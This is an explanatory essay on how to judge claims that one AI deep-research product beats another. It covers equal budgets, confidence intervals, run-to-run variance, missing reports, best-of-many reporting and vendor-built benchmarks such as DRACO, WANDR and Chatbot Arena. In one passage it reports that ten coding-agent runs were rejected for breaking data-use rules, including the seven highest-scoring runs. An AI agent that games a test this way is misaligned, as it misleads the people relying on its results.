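Whether systems should have equal budgets depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a harness has a better design, the budgets should match, because otherwise extra searching could explain the result. A good control is a simple harness with the same budget, which it could use to answer each question several times and choose the most common answer. If the simple harness does as well as the complicated one, the complicated design has not improved the result.

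Buyers have less reason to want equal budgets. The vendor decides how much computing a subscription includes, and a product that searches more for the same price is a better deal. Limiting every product to 20 searches would make the comparison more controlled, but it would test versions that nobody can buy. The score should still appear alongside the price and waiting time, since both matter to buyers.

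Equal budgets are also hard to define. A token limit favours expensive models because it doesn't account for their higher price per token. A dollar limit favours cheap models and developers who own their computers, while a time limit favours systems that run many agents at once. Any low limit may also severely impair a system designed for long runs.

Researchers can test systems at several budgets instead of choosing one. If a system leads at 10 cents, $1 and $5 per report, its lead is unlikely to come just from spending more. Researchers should say if it leads only at $5. Hosted products offer few budget settings, but Google's two developer versions are similar to such settings, since one uses about 80 searches and the other up to 160. Researchers could give their own system the same search allowances and compare each result with the corresponding version.

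## How large must a lead be to rule out chance?

Even when two systems have equal budgets, one can score higher by luck. Scores vary for four reasons:

- The tester picked these questions out of many possible ones, and they may happen to suit one system.
- The same system can search and reason differently each time it runs.
- The judge can grade the same report differently on a second reading.
- The web changes, so the same search may return different pages.

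*DR Tulu* (2025), the paper on DR Tulu 2's predecessor, found that the same search query, sent twice within minutes, returned noticeably different results. The differences were larger after a week.

How much of the variation in scores comes from the judge depends on the task. *ModalSearcher* (2026) describes a system that searches with text and images. In five runs on 300 questions, its accuracy had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.2 points. When GPT-4o graded one set of answers five times, the standard deviation was 0.4 points. But in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use visual tools, GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across full runs and 0.95 points across regradings of saved runs.

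### Comparing two systems task by task

In a paired comparison, both systems attempt the same tasks, and the tester subtracts one system's score from the other's on each task. Hard tasks tend to lower both scores, so the subtraction removes much of the variation due to difficulty.

Here is an invented example. Systems A and B each write reports on the same 100 tasks, and the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average difference would typically vary with a new set of similar tasks, is:

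standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of tasks) = 5 ÷ √100 = 0.5

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) on each side of the measured lead. If A leads by 0.3 points, roughly LongCat's margin on DeepResearch Bench, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.3, which includes zero, so B could easily be the better system. If A leads by 3 points, the interval runs from about 2 to 4, and chance in the choice of tasks is a poor explanation for the lead.

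Without pairing, the result would be much less precise. If each system's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points and the tester treated the two sets as coming from different tasks, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

Before running a test, a developer can work out how many tasks it needs. Power is the probability that a test will detect a real lead of a given size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. For 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, it simplifies to:

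number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² ÷ lead²

For a true lead of 0.3, this is 7.84 × 25 ÷ 0.09, or about 2,200 tasks. Halving the lead quadruples the number of tasks needed.

| Lead | 95% interval with 100 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | about 2,200 |
| 1 | 0.0 to 2.0 | about 200 |
| 3 | 2.0 to 4.0 | about 22 |

With only 100 tasks, a test would detect a true lead of 0.3 less than 10% of the time.

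Large tests can have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra answered nine more BrowseComp questions correctly than Claude Opus 5, a lead of 0.7 points. The 95% interval for that lead, calculated from the two overall scores alone, runs from about −1.5 to 2.9 points, which includes zero. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the interval, but that requires each model's result on every question. The lead would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 21 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. With 21 such questions, GPT-6 Astra would have been right on 15 and Claude on six.

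*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used paired tests to compare nine models. Each model had to discover the hidden equations of 80 simulated systems by buying experiments. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and each was significantly ahead of the next model. The other seven solved between 17 and 24, and the tests found no significant differences among them, so the data do not support ranking them from third to ninth.

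Treating questions as independent when they share the same material can make the standard error too small. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. Rubric criteria can also be related. On DeepResearch Bench II, a system that misunderstands one task can fail dozens of criteria at once, so the tester should calculate the standard error from the 132 task scores, not from the 9,430 criteria.

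### Why resampling questions is not enough

Many testers calculate the interval by bootstrapping. For a test with 150 questions, a program draws 150 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Every draw reuses the saved answers. If a lucky search gave the system the right answer to question 17, that answer is right in every draw that includes question 17. The program never reruns the system, so it can't show what another run would have produced.

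*PANINI-DR* (2026), which introduces a research system of the same name, shows why this matters. The team gave several systems 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, whose stored documents kept the web from changing. The main results come from one run per system, and bootstrapping gave PANINI-DR a 16-point lead over its closest rival, SLEUTH, with an interval from 8 to 24. The paper notes that such intervals don't cover variation between runs. The team therefore also ran the systems twice more. These are the numbers of correct answers for five of them:

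| System | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 110 | 107 | 110 | 109.0 |
| SLEUTH | 86 | 91 | 84 | 87.0 |
| Open Deep Search | 80 | 88 | 93 | 87.0 |
| IterResearch | 82 | 83 | 80 | 81.7 |
| Omni-Decision | 71 | 68 | 59 | 66.0 |

PANINI-DR's worst run beat every rival's best run, so its lead on these questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of the other systems is much less certain. SLEUTH beat Open Deep Search by six questions in the first run and lost by nine in the third, and their averages are equal.

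Bootstrapping accounts for luck that affects each question separately, because that luck adds to the spread of the saved scores and widens the interval. But we can't tell from one run how much of the spread is luck, or measure the effect of something that changes many answers at once, such as an afternoon-long search outage.

Asking each question several times separates luck in the answers from variation due to the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, and luck in the answers causes two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Further repeats help less and less, because they can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM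 Evals* (2025) found that luck in the answers usually causes more variance than the choice of questions in real tests of language models, too.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

The largest study of variation between runs comes from coding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 software problems, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

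Most published scores come from a single run. Here, a combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a developer could report a gain of two or three points without having improved anything.

Setting the temperature to zero did not solve this. In theory the model then always picks the most likely token, but small rounding differences on the servers can still change its choice. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and ended with a broken program, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the problem. Lowering the temperature for consistency can also weaken the system being tested. One model's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero.

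Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. At the median standard deviation they observed (1.5 points), detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. These runs all use the same 500 problems, so adding more would not show whether the gain extends to other problems.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

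### Repeated runs of research agents

Coding agents work on stored files and pass or fail fixed tests, so their figures may not apply to systems that search the web and write reports. The closest equivalent for commercial products is the TaxoBench test by Zhang and colleagues. Across its three runs, the best and worst products kept their ranks, but scores varied more than when models only organised papers they were given.

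Detecting a 2-point lead between two products would take about 35 runs of each if both varied as much as OpenAI's did there, with a standard deviation of about three points. This estimate uses the same calculation as Bjarnason and colleagues. At 72 topics per run, it means about 2,500 reports per product. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the number of runs needed could be much lower or higher.

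A system's score can stay stable while the content of its reports changes a lot. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent Google's Deep Research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times on one day. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.12 for named things such as companies and hacker groups, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports had only about two cited pages in common.

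The study tested one product on one question. It didn't score the reports, and different pages can support the same fact, so all ten could have been equally good. But almost none of the sources in one report appeared in the next, so a reader would have to check each report's sources separately.

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, looked for the causes of variation between runs. They ran an open research agent ten times on each of 20 questions, using a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. Two runs gave different answers about half the time when they allowed randomness only in the first step, but about a third of the time when they allowed it only in the third step. An early choice affects every later search, so long research tasks may be especially variable.

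The team then tried to make an agent more consistent on 20 harder questions. It had to write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format, and in the early steps it ran only the searches that several independent attempts had proposed. The chance that two runs disagreed fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. Twenty questions are too few to be confident about the gain in accuracy, but making the agent more consistent doesn't seem to have made it less accurate.

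Systems that analyse data can reach different conclusions from run to run even without searching the web. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed the same simulated financial data three times. Each of the three strongest models reached the same conclusion all three times in 70–85% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-32B did so in 45% of cases with no effect to find and 15% of cases with a weak effect. A second run of an AI scientist system may therefore reverse the conclusion of the first.

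Not every comparison needs dozens of runs. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tested agents on live websites and found a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points over three runs, while its own method led by at least 4.9 points. The large test, with up to 2,524 queries, probably helped keep the standard deviation small. Scores on small tests vary far more. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), two evaluations of the same model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with 50 tasks.

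### Missing reports

A system may time out, refuse a task or return an empty page. The tester then has to decide how to score the missing report, and that choice can change which system wins.

In the main PANINI-DR test, the system Re-TRAC gave no answer to 83 of the 150 questions, which the team counted as wrong. The last row shows the results if each system's unanswered questions are dropped instead.

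| | PANINI-DR | Re-TRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 110 | 59 |
| No answer | 4 | 83 |
| Score on all 150 questions | 73.3% | 39.3% |
| Score on answered questions only | 75.3% | 88.1% |

Dropping the failures would have turned Re-TRAC's 34-point deficit into a 13-point lead. But the two systems would then have been scored on different questions, and Re-TRAC may have answered mostly the easier ones. A customer would also care that more than half of the answers were missing.

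Counting failures as zero also has a drawback, because Re-TRAC's low score may partly reflect a poor set-up. Its final step sometimes returned a search request instead of an answer, and the team ran it without the model its developers had trained for it.

A second result that leaves out the same questions for both systems is also useful. SLEUTH did not answer 19 questions because the input had become too long. When those questions are left out for both systems, PANINI-DR's lead falls from 16.0 points to 9.2, with an interval from 0.8 to 17.6. Someone choosing between the systems as they stand needs the 16.0-point figure, but the 9.2-point figure better shows how they compare when both can answer.

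Even a few missing reports matter when a lead is small. Suppose a product averages 54 points on 97 reports and fails to deliver three more. Counting those three as zero lowers its average by 1.6 points to 52.4, a drop more than five times the size of a 0.3-point lead. Meituan scored different numbers of reports for different systems, so readers need to know how it treated any missing ones. A sensible rule, set before the test, is to retry a task if the tester's connection failed and give zero if the product failed.

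### The best of many results

Running a system several times and publishing the best score makes it look better than it is. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five will be about 1.7 points above the average, and the best of ten about 2.3 points above.

Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, show how much this can matter. Their agents spend hours or days improving a solution to a single problem. Eight identical runs on one programming problem ended with scores from 68.3 to 100.0. The team's method regularly splits the agent into four copies, which keep the saved files but start with an empty chat history, and continues with the most successful copy. On the same problem, the team compared three methods with equal budgets:

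| Method | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 100.2 | 84.3 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 99.3 | 88.9 |
| Fork-and-flush | 99.0 | 92.8 |

The two columns put the methods in exactly opposite orders. A user who can afford only one attempt should look at the average.

The best run can be the right measure if one success is enough. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) judges agents by their best attempt because a single new insight may be valuable to a scientist, so it does not treat its test as a leaderboard. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which ranks agents, uses the median of three attempts at each task. Its leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds, and the published score is 36.5%.

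A system can also make several attempts and choose between them as part of its normal work, as long as it doesn't use the test's answers to choose. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka selected the best of three programs using one set of flights, then scored it on another set that the agents had never seen. The selected programs were reliably better than those from a single attempt. But the team first had to reject ten of the 312 runs for breaking the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores.

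If one system gets several attempts, the other should too. The PANINI-DR team gave SLEUTH eight attempts per question, which roughly matched the computing PANINI-DR used, and took its most common answer. PANINI-DR's lead shrank to 8.7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 16.0.

Developers can also choose which tests to report. Suppose two systems are equally good and a developer compares them on 20 independent benchmarks. With the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark will show a significant difference. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25%. This works only if the developer reports how many comparisons it made, including those that came out badly.

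The same problem arises when a benchmark has several measures. If two equal systems are scored on five unrelated qualities, each has a 97% chance of leading on at least one. Real measures usually overlap, which lowers that figure, but a developer can often find one that favors its system. On MoNaCo, a benchmark whose answers are often lists, PANINI-DR scored 0.064 lower than HyMem on the official measure, F1. It scored 0.070 higher on the team's own measure, which gives credit only for correct answers that the saved evidence supports. The intervals for both differences exclude zero. The paper reports both results, but a developer who published only one could have claimed a clear win for either system.

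## Does it matter who builds the test?

A company that builds its own test chooses the tasks, the scoring criteria, the rivals and the rivals' settings. Any of these choices can favour its own system without anyone intending it.

Suppose a company makes a research product for financial analysts. Its staff write tasks about company accounts, and the experts they hire award marks for tables of figures. The staff know how to get the best results from their own product, and they run the rivals on default settings. While preparing the test, they notice that their product fails to convert currencies, so they fix it. Each step is reasonable, but together they give the product an advantage it wouldn't have on a test built by a rival. The FARS study had a similar problem, because FARS had generated the research proposals that the other systems worked from.

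### Perplexity's DRACO

Nine of the ten people who wrote *DRACO* work at Perplexity, and the tenth is at Harvard. They began with 1,000 difficult requests that people had sent to Perplexity's deep-research product in September and October 2025. A request counted as difficult if the user gave the answer a thumbs-down or otherwise seemed unhappy with it. A language model removed personal details and made the requests clearer and often broader. A question about the pay of Google's chief executive, for example, could become one that also covered Meta and Apple. The team then removed requests with no clear standard for a good answer and chose 100 tasks in ten subjects, in proportion to how often Perplexity's users ask about each subject.

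Twenty-six experts, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the rubrics with help from a language model. Once a second expert had accepted a rubric, the team ran Perplexity's product on the task. If the product scored above 90%, the team returned the rubric to the first expert, as it did for about 45% of the tasks. The finished rubrics average 39 criteria, about half of them on factual accuracy. A criterion can add at most 20 points, but dangerous medical advice can subtract 500.

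The main judge was Gemini 3 Pro, which Perplexity chose with the help of an internal study of how well judges agree with people. Two other judges scored the same reports:

| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's product on Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity's product on Opus 4.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
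| Google's product | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI's product on o3 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |
| OpenAI's product on o4-mini | 41.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |

Perplexity's product running on Opus 4.6 came first with every judge. Its lead over the best rival fell from 10.7 points with Gemini judging to 5.4 with Sonnet. The version running on Opus 4.5 led the best rival by 7.4 points with Gemini but only 0.2 with Sonnet. The paper calls the ranking stable across judges, but OpenAI's o3 version drops below Claude Opus 4.5 with both other judges.

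Perplexity also came first in every subject only because the paper counts the better of its two versions in each one. On its own, the Opus 4.6 version beat all the rivals in eight of the ten subjects, and the Opus 4.5 version did so in nine.

The choice of rivals may have helped Perplexity too. It tested its own live product, which ran on a newly released base model, but tested the others through APIs. OpenAI's entry was an o3 version dated June 2025, although OpenAI moved ChatGPT's deep research to GPT-5.2 the same month that DRACO appeared. Anthropic's Research feature has no API, so Perplexity tested ordinary Claude models with search and code tools. The paper discloses all this, and collecting hundreds of reports by hand from rivals' apps would have been slow.

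The comparison with Claude is still the most informative, because both systems used the same base model. Perplexity's system added 10.7 points to Opus 4.6 and 20.5 to Opus 4.5. A larger token budget probably doesn't explain much of these gains, since Perplexity's system read about 779,000 tokens per task with Opus 4.6 and the plain model read about 691,000.

### Which way does the selection push?

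Choosing requests from dissatisfied users works against Perplexity. If two products each fail on 20% of requests, but on different ones, a test built only from the first product's failures will make it look much worse than the second. The 90% rule also works against Perplexity, because experts revised a rubric when Perplexity did very well on it, but a rival could score 95% without triggering a revision.

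But other choices may favour Perplexity. Its users may tend to ask questions it handles well, and the test copies their mix of subjects. The rewriting also added details such as the user's profession and the format of the answer. The paper explains that successful outcomes on Perplexity "correlate with richer upfront context", so these details may have moved the requests towards what the product does best, although clearer instructions could help every system.

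Perplexity also had time to fix what users complained about, while rivals never saw those complaints. The requests date from autumn 2025, and Çıtak reported that the company released DRACO together with a product upgrade in February 2026. There is no evidence that its engineers tuned the product on the 100 tasks themselves.

The published results aren't enough to work out the combined size of these effects. The filter for dissatisfied users is the clearest of them, and it makes it hard to argue that Perplexity simply picked easy questions for itself. A good check would be to build a second set of tasks the same way from another product's dissatisfied users and see whether Perplexity still leads.

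### Perplexity's WANDR

In July 2026 Perplexity released a second benchmark, WANDR, which tests whether a system can collect a large set of facts with evidence for each. gmagazine, reposting an article from MarkTechPost, describes 500 tasks modelled on real use. One task is to find at least 70 American companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. The system must supply one source for each appointment and another for the company's stock-market listing, which makes 140 records, compared with 245 for the median task.

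WANDR has no answer key. For each record, the system submits a web address, an excerpt and an answer. The grader fetches the page again and checks that the excerpt is there and supports every requirement. One score (soft F1) gives partial credit for incomplete items, and another (hard F1) counts an item only if all its records are correct.

| System | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Search as Code) | 0.363 | 0.133 |
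| Anthropic | 0.249 | 0.072 |
| Best score among the other four | 0.121 | 0.035 |

Perplexity won by a wide margin but did badly in absolute terms. Of the pages it submitted, 41.4% missed a substantive requirement.

An obvious complaint is that WANDR rewards what Perplexity does well. Search as Code lets the model write a program that runs many searches, filters the results and removes duplicates. That suits a task with hundreds of similar records, and the reposted article itself says the method "fits this task shape well". In Perplexity's defence, recruiters and market analysts do need lists like these, so a product that compiles them better is more useful to them. But the result doesn't show that the product would write a better report on, say, the causes of a housing shortage.

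The grader could also favor Perplexity's system. According to the instructions in Perplexity's *WANDR* repository, the grader fetches cited pages through Perplexity's own service, then uses OpenAI's for judging. A rival could lose credit for a sound record if Perplexity's service can't open a page the rival has read, and Perplexity's system is presumably less likely to cite such pages. Repeating the grading with a different fetching service would show whether this affects the scores. The repository also connects to Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for developers, so Anthropic's score is again not a score for Claude's Research feature.

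Perplexity's lead was larger before outsiders could run the test. In posts collected by PulseAugur, the company put its score at 0.386 and the next best system's at 0.152. At release the gap was 0.114, about half as large, mostly because the runner-up's score was higher. The runner-up isn't named in the posts, so its higher score at release could be due to a new rival, a better set-up or a change to the tasks.

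### When vendors test each other

Using someone else's benchmark doesn't remove the problem, because the vendor still decides how to run its rivals' systems. In the same posts, Perplexity gave itself 0.871 on DeepSearchQA and Anthropic 0.815. Anthropic had already reported 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The two companies may have used different models, budgets or versions of the score, but a reader who saw only Perplexity's figures would think Anthropic was behind.

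Parallel, a company that sells web search and research services, published a BrowseComp comparison in September 2026. Its best configuration came first with 94%, ahead of Perplexity with 86% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 85%. OpenAI reports 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Parallel used only 100 of the test's 1,266 questions, so chance could explain the gap between the two GPT-5.6 Sol scores, but so could the settings. Parallel is also one of the six providers in WANDR's standard configuration, where only Perplexity and Anthropic scored above 0.121.

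### Open leaderboards

An open leaderboard gives every entrant the same tasks and scoring. The organisers of DeepResearch Bench can score an entry from its reports on the 100 tasks, without access to the system that wrote them. The tasks and reference reports are public, so a developer can score its system privately as often as it likes, adjust it, and submit the best set of reports. The submitted reports wouldn't show how many earlier sets the developer had discarded.

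The best-documented case of selective submission is on Chatbot Arena, which works like Search Arena but ranks ordinary language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of Chatbot Arena's head-to-head contests and found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased models in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025.

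To see how much this could help, the team entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have climbed the ranking without improving its model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

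Private testing also gives companies more of the users' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on an Arena-like test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks, so a higher rank can partly reflect training on Arena-style questions.

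Many of the team work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena and began investigating after it thought the site was showing one of them too rarely. The paper discloses this interest. It is unlikely to have affected the experiment with identical copies, since the scores came from the Arena's own voters.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions. The Arena could do that because the private tests run on its site. DeepResearch Bench couldn't enforce such a rule, because it has no record of the runs that developers score themselves. Besides repeating runs until one scores well by chance, developers can see which criteria their reports failed on the benchmark's public tasks and change the system to meet them.

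### The case for vendors' tests

Vendors know what people ask. Perplexity drew on tens of millions of requests to build DRACO, and none of the 13 other benchmarks in its paper's comparison takes its tasks directly from a widely used deep-research product. Vendors can also pay for expertise. An expert typically took 45 to 60 minutes to draft one DRACO rubric, not counting reviews and revisions.

Once a test is public, rivals can read its criteria, object to them and run their own systems on it, as has happened with DRACO. By June 2026, the *DRACO* leaderboard on the website Steel.dev had collected scores from Anthropic, the Chinese company MiniMax and OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. The highest was 86.4%, for Claude Mythos 5.

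These scores neither confirm nor overturn Perplexity's ranking, because nobody retested its product. They also don't show that Mythos 5 is better than Perplexity's product, which scored 70.5%, because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and the choice of judge makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% in Anthropic's evaluation but 58.8% in OpenRouter's, which used a Gemini judge. According to the leaderboard, the judge that Perplexity used is no longer available, so a rival couldn't reproduce the original conditions exactly.

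Outsiders also can't check how Perplexity selected and rewrote the requests. It kept the raw requests even from its own analysts to protect users' privacy. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard published an article about DRACO, but this isn't an independent check because the benchmark's Harvard co-author is affiliated with the institute.

### Outside testers

An outside tester may also have something to sell. FutureSearch built *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, 2025) and used it to compare the main vendors' research products. The benchmark's June 2026 leaderboard covers only language models and has no FutureSearch entry, so the firm has no direct stake in who wins. But FutureSearch also builds research and forecasting agents, so it has an indirect interest in how people rate the alternatives. On its evaluation page, it invites others to get in touch about running on its benchmarks and doesn't say who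 funds it. Epoch AI republishes the leaderboard's scores, so their appearance there doesn't independently confirm them.

FutureSearch does compete on forecasting tests, and it has come first on two that it built itself. In the latest, agents use stored web pages to predict events. FutureSearch's error score was 0.116, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 5. The firm published careful checks for leaked answers, but its entry combines forecasts from several agents, including one that runs on Claude Opus 5, while each rival is a single agent. A combination of rival agents would have been a fairer comparison.

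FutureSearch's agents have also entered contests run by other organisations. They ranked second of 284 in a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and 32nd of 588 on ForecastBench, and won three of 13 shorter tournaments between June and November. The opponents differ from those in FutureSearch's own tests, so these results are only a rough check. They support the claim that the agents are strong, but not that they are the best.

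Outside testing gives some support to Perplexity's claim that its search engine leads on WideSearch, a test with 200 tasks that require complete tables of facts. OpenRouter ran WideSearch with four search providers, keeping the model fixed while changing the provider, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search scored highest, at 84.0%. On OpenRouter's versions of two other tests, Perplexity's search led one with 89.0% and Parallel's led the other with 77.0%. These results concern search engines, and OpenRouter has an interest of its own because it has used DRACO to evaluate a system it calls Fusion.

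Among tests of complete products, DRBench Pro comes closest to contradicting DRACO. OpenAI's o3 product finished slightly ahead of Perplexity's on DRBench Pro but behind it on DRACO. Both results could be right, because DRBench Pro measures only coverage and tested Sonar Deep Research, the version Perplexity sells to developers, while DRACO tested the live product running on Claude Opus.

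## What evidence makes a claim of superiority credible?

Meituan's September 2026 comparison of LongCat with three commercial products is a good example because the company used public benchmarks, tested recent versions of the products, and published enough detail for readers to find the weak points.

### LongCat against three products

For the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, Meituan ran the deep-research products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the vendors' apps, with each product's own tools and budget. It selected GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both at extra-high reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-5.5 judged the reports on DeepResearch Bench and DeepResearch Bench II, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged those on ResearchRubrics. The paper also includes results from Meituan's private benchmark.

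| Test | LongCat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | LongCat's lead over the best product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55.25 | 54.95 | 53.43 | 50.21 | +0.30 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | 51.35 | 47.16 | 48.18 | 46.72 | +3.17 |
| ResearchRubrics | 79.83 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 64.92 | +5.62 |
| Meituan's own test | 76.04 | 76.59 | 61.42 | 42.49 | −0.55 |

LongCat had the highest score on all three public tests, but its lead on DeepResearch Bench was only 0.30 points. It led on comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, but its readability score of 49.96 was lower than OpenAI's 51.51 and Anthropic's 51.35, so a buyer who has to read the reports might rank the systems differently. Meituan says its reports can be "lengthy, dense, or repetitive". One of its published examples, about generative AI and the labour market, is more than 121,000 characters long. The example scored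 only 11.43 out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench II and omitted two studies the rubric required.

LongCat's lead would have been 7.41 points instead of 0.30 if the same reports had been compared with the old OpenAI entry on the benchmark's official leaderboard (47.84). The leaderboard also listed two systems that scored higher than LongCat, ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch (55.99) and cellcog-max (55.78), so the result supports a claim about three products but not a claim that LongCat leads the field.

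The leads of 3.17 and 5.62 points are harder to dismiss, but both come from benchmarks that Meituan also used in development. Its experiments on planning and editing used questions from DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics that the team had already inspected. LongCat's agents never saw the rubrics, but a team that studies its system's failures on particular questions may end up fitting the system to them. A test on new questions would show whether the leads hold.

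### Missing reports and missing grades

LongCat's averages cover every task on the three public tests. According to the appendix, Meituan left missing reports out of the averages, and the number of scored reports varied between systems. The appendix doesn't give the number of scored reports for the rivals. On ResearchRubrics, the OpenAI and Google scores cover only the questions for which both products had a scored report.

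Leaving missing reports out of a product's average could help or hurt LongCat in the comparison. If the reports were missing because the product failed, counting them as zero would have increased LongCat's lead. If they were lost for some other reason, the averages cover different questions. For example, if OpenAI's product had scored reports for only 90 of the 100 tasks on DeepResearch Bench, and LongCat averaged more than about 58 on the other ten, LongCat would have trailed on the 90 they shared. The number of scored reports for each system, and a second result on shared tasks only, would show whether the missing reports affected LongCat's lead.

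Meituan took Anthropic's total ResearchRubrics score of 72.91 from an outside source and had no complete set of task grades to check it against. The 5.62-point lead is over OpenAI's product, so an error in Anthropic's score would affect that lead only if the true score was above 74.21.

Meituan also states that its results "do not establish statistical significance". It calculated 95% intervals for its editing experiments but not for the comparison with the products. In a paired comparison, the 95% interval for a 0.30-point lead on 100 tasks would exclude zero only if the per-task score differences between the two systems had a standard deviation below about 1.5 points. That limit rises to about 19 points for the 3.17-point lead on 132 tasks and about 29 points for the 5.62-point lead on 101 tasks. The two larger leads are therefore much less likely to be due to the choice of tasks, though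 the missing reports make these limits approximate.

### Second place at home

On Meituan's own test, LongCat finished 0.55 points behind OpenAI's product. The two systems scored almost the same on content. LongCat was 4.2 points ahead on analysis and 21.7 behind on presentation.

The published scores imply that content and analysis each count for four-ninths of the total and presentation for one-ninth. OpenAI's lead would have been 5.8 points if the three were weighted equally, and LongCat would have come first if presentation were excluded. Outsiders can't tell which weighting is fairer, because Meituan doesn't describe the tasks or the model that did the scoring.

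Meituan deserves credit for reporting a loss on its own test, including in the abstract. It also disclosed nearly every weakness described here. Meituan could fairly claim that in September 2026 LongCat scored higher than three products on two public tests and about the same as the best of them on a third. The comparison is much weaker evidence that LongCat has a better design or does better research.

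### Evidence for a higher score

A claim about scores needs dated versions of the systems, complete outputs and intervals.

Evaluation dates are easy to provide. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, compares it with commercial products on ResearchRubrics and states that the team collected the products' reports from their official websites between 2 and 15 December 2025, using default settings. Many researchers omit such details. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full gave the evaluation date. Among those that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% said whether it was on.

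Complete outputs include every report, even the failures, with a count for each system. Developers are more willing to share code than complete outputs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released random seeds or records of their runs. Outsiders have no code to rerun for a hosted product, but with the saved reports from LongCat and the products, anyone could count the missing reports and calculate the intervals.

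The uncertainty interval also has to match the claim. A developer may mean only that its system did better on these 100 tasks, in which case the uncertainty comes from repeated runs and from the judge. Usually the developer wants readers to expect the same result on similar tasks, so the interval must also allow for the choice of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of tasks from performance on similar tasks.

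### Evidence for a better design

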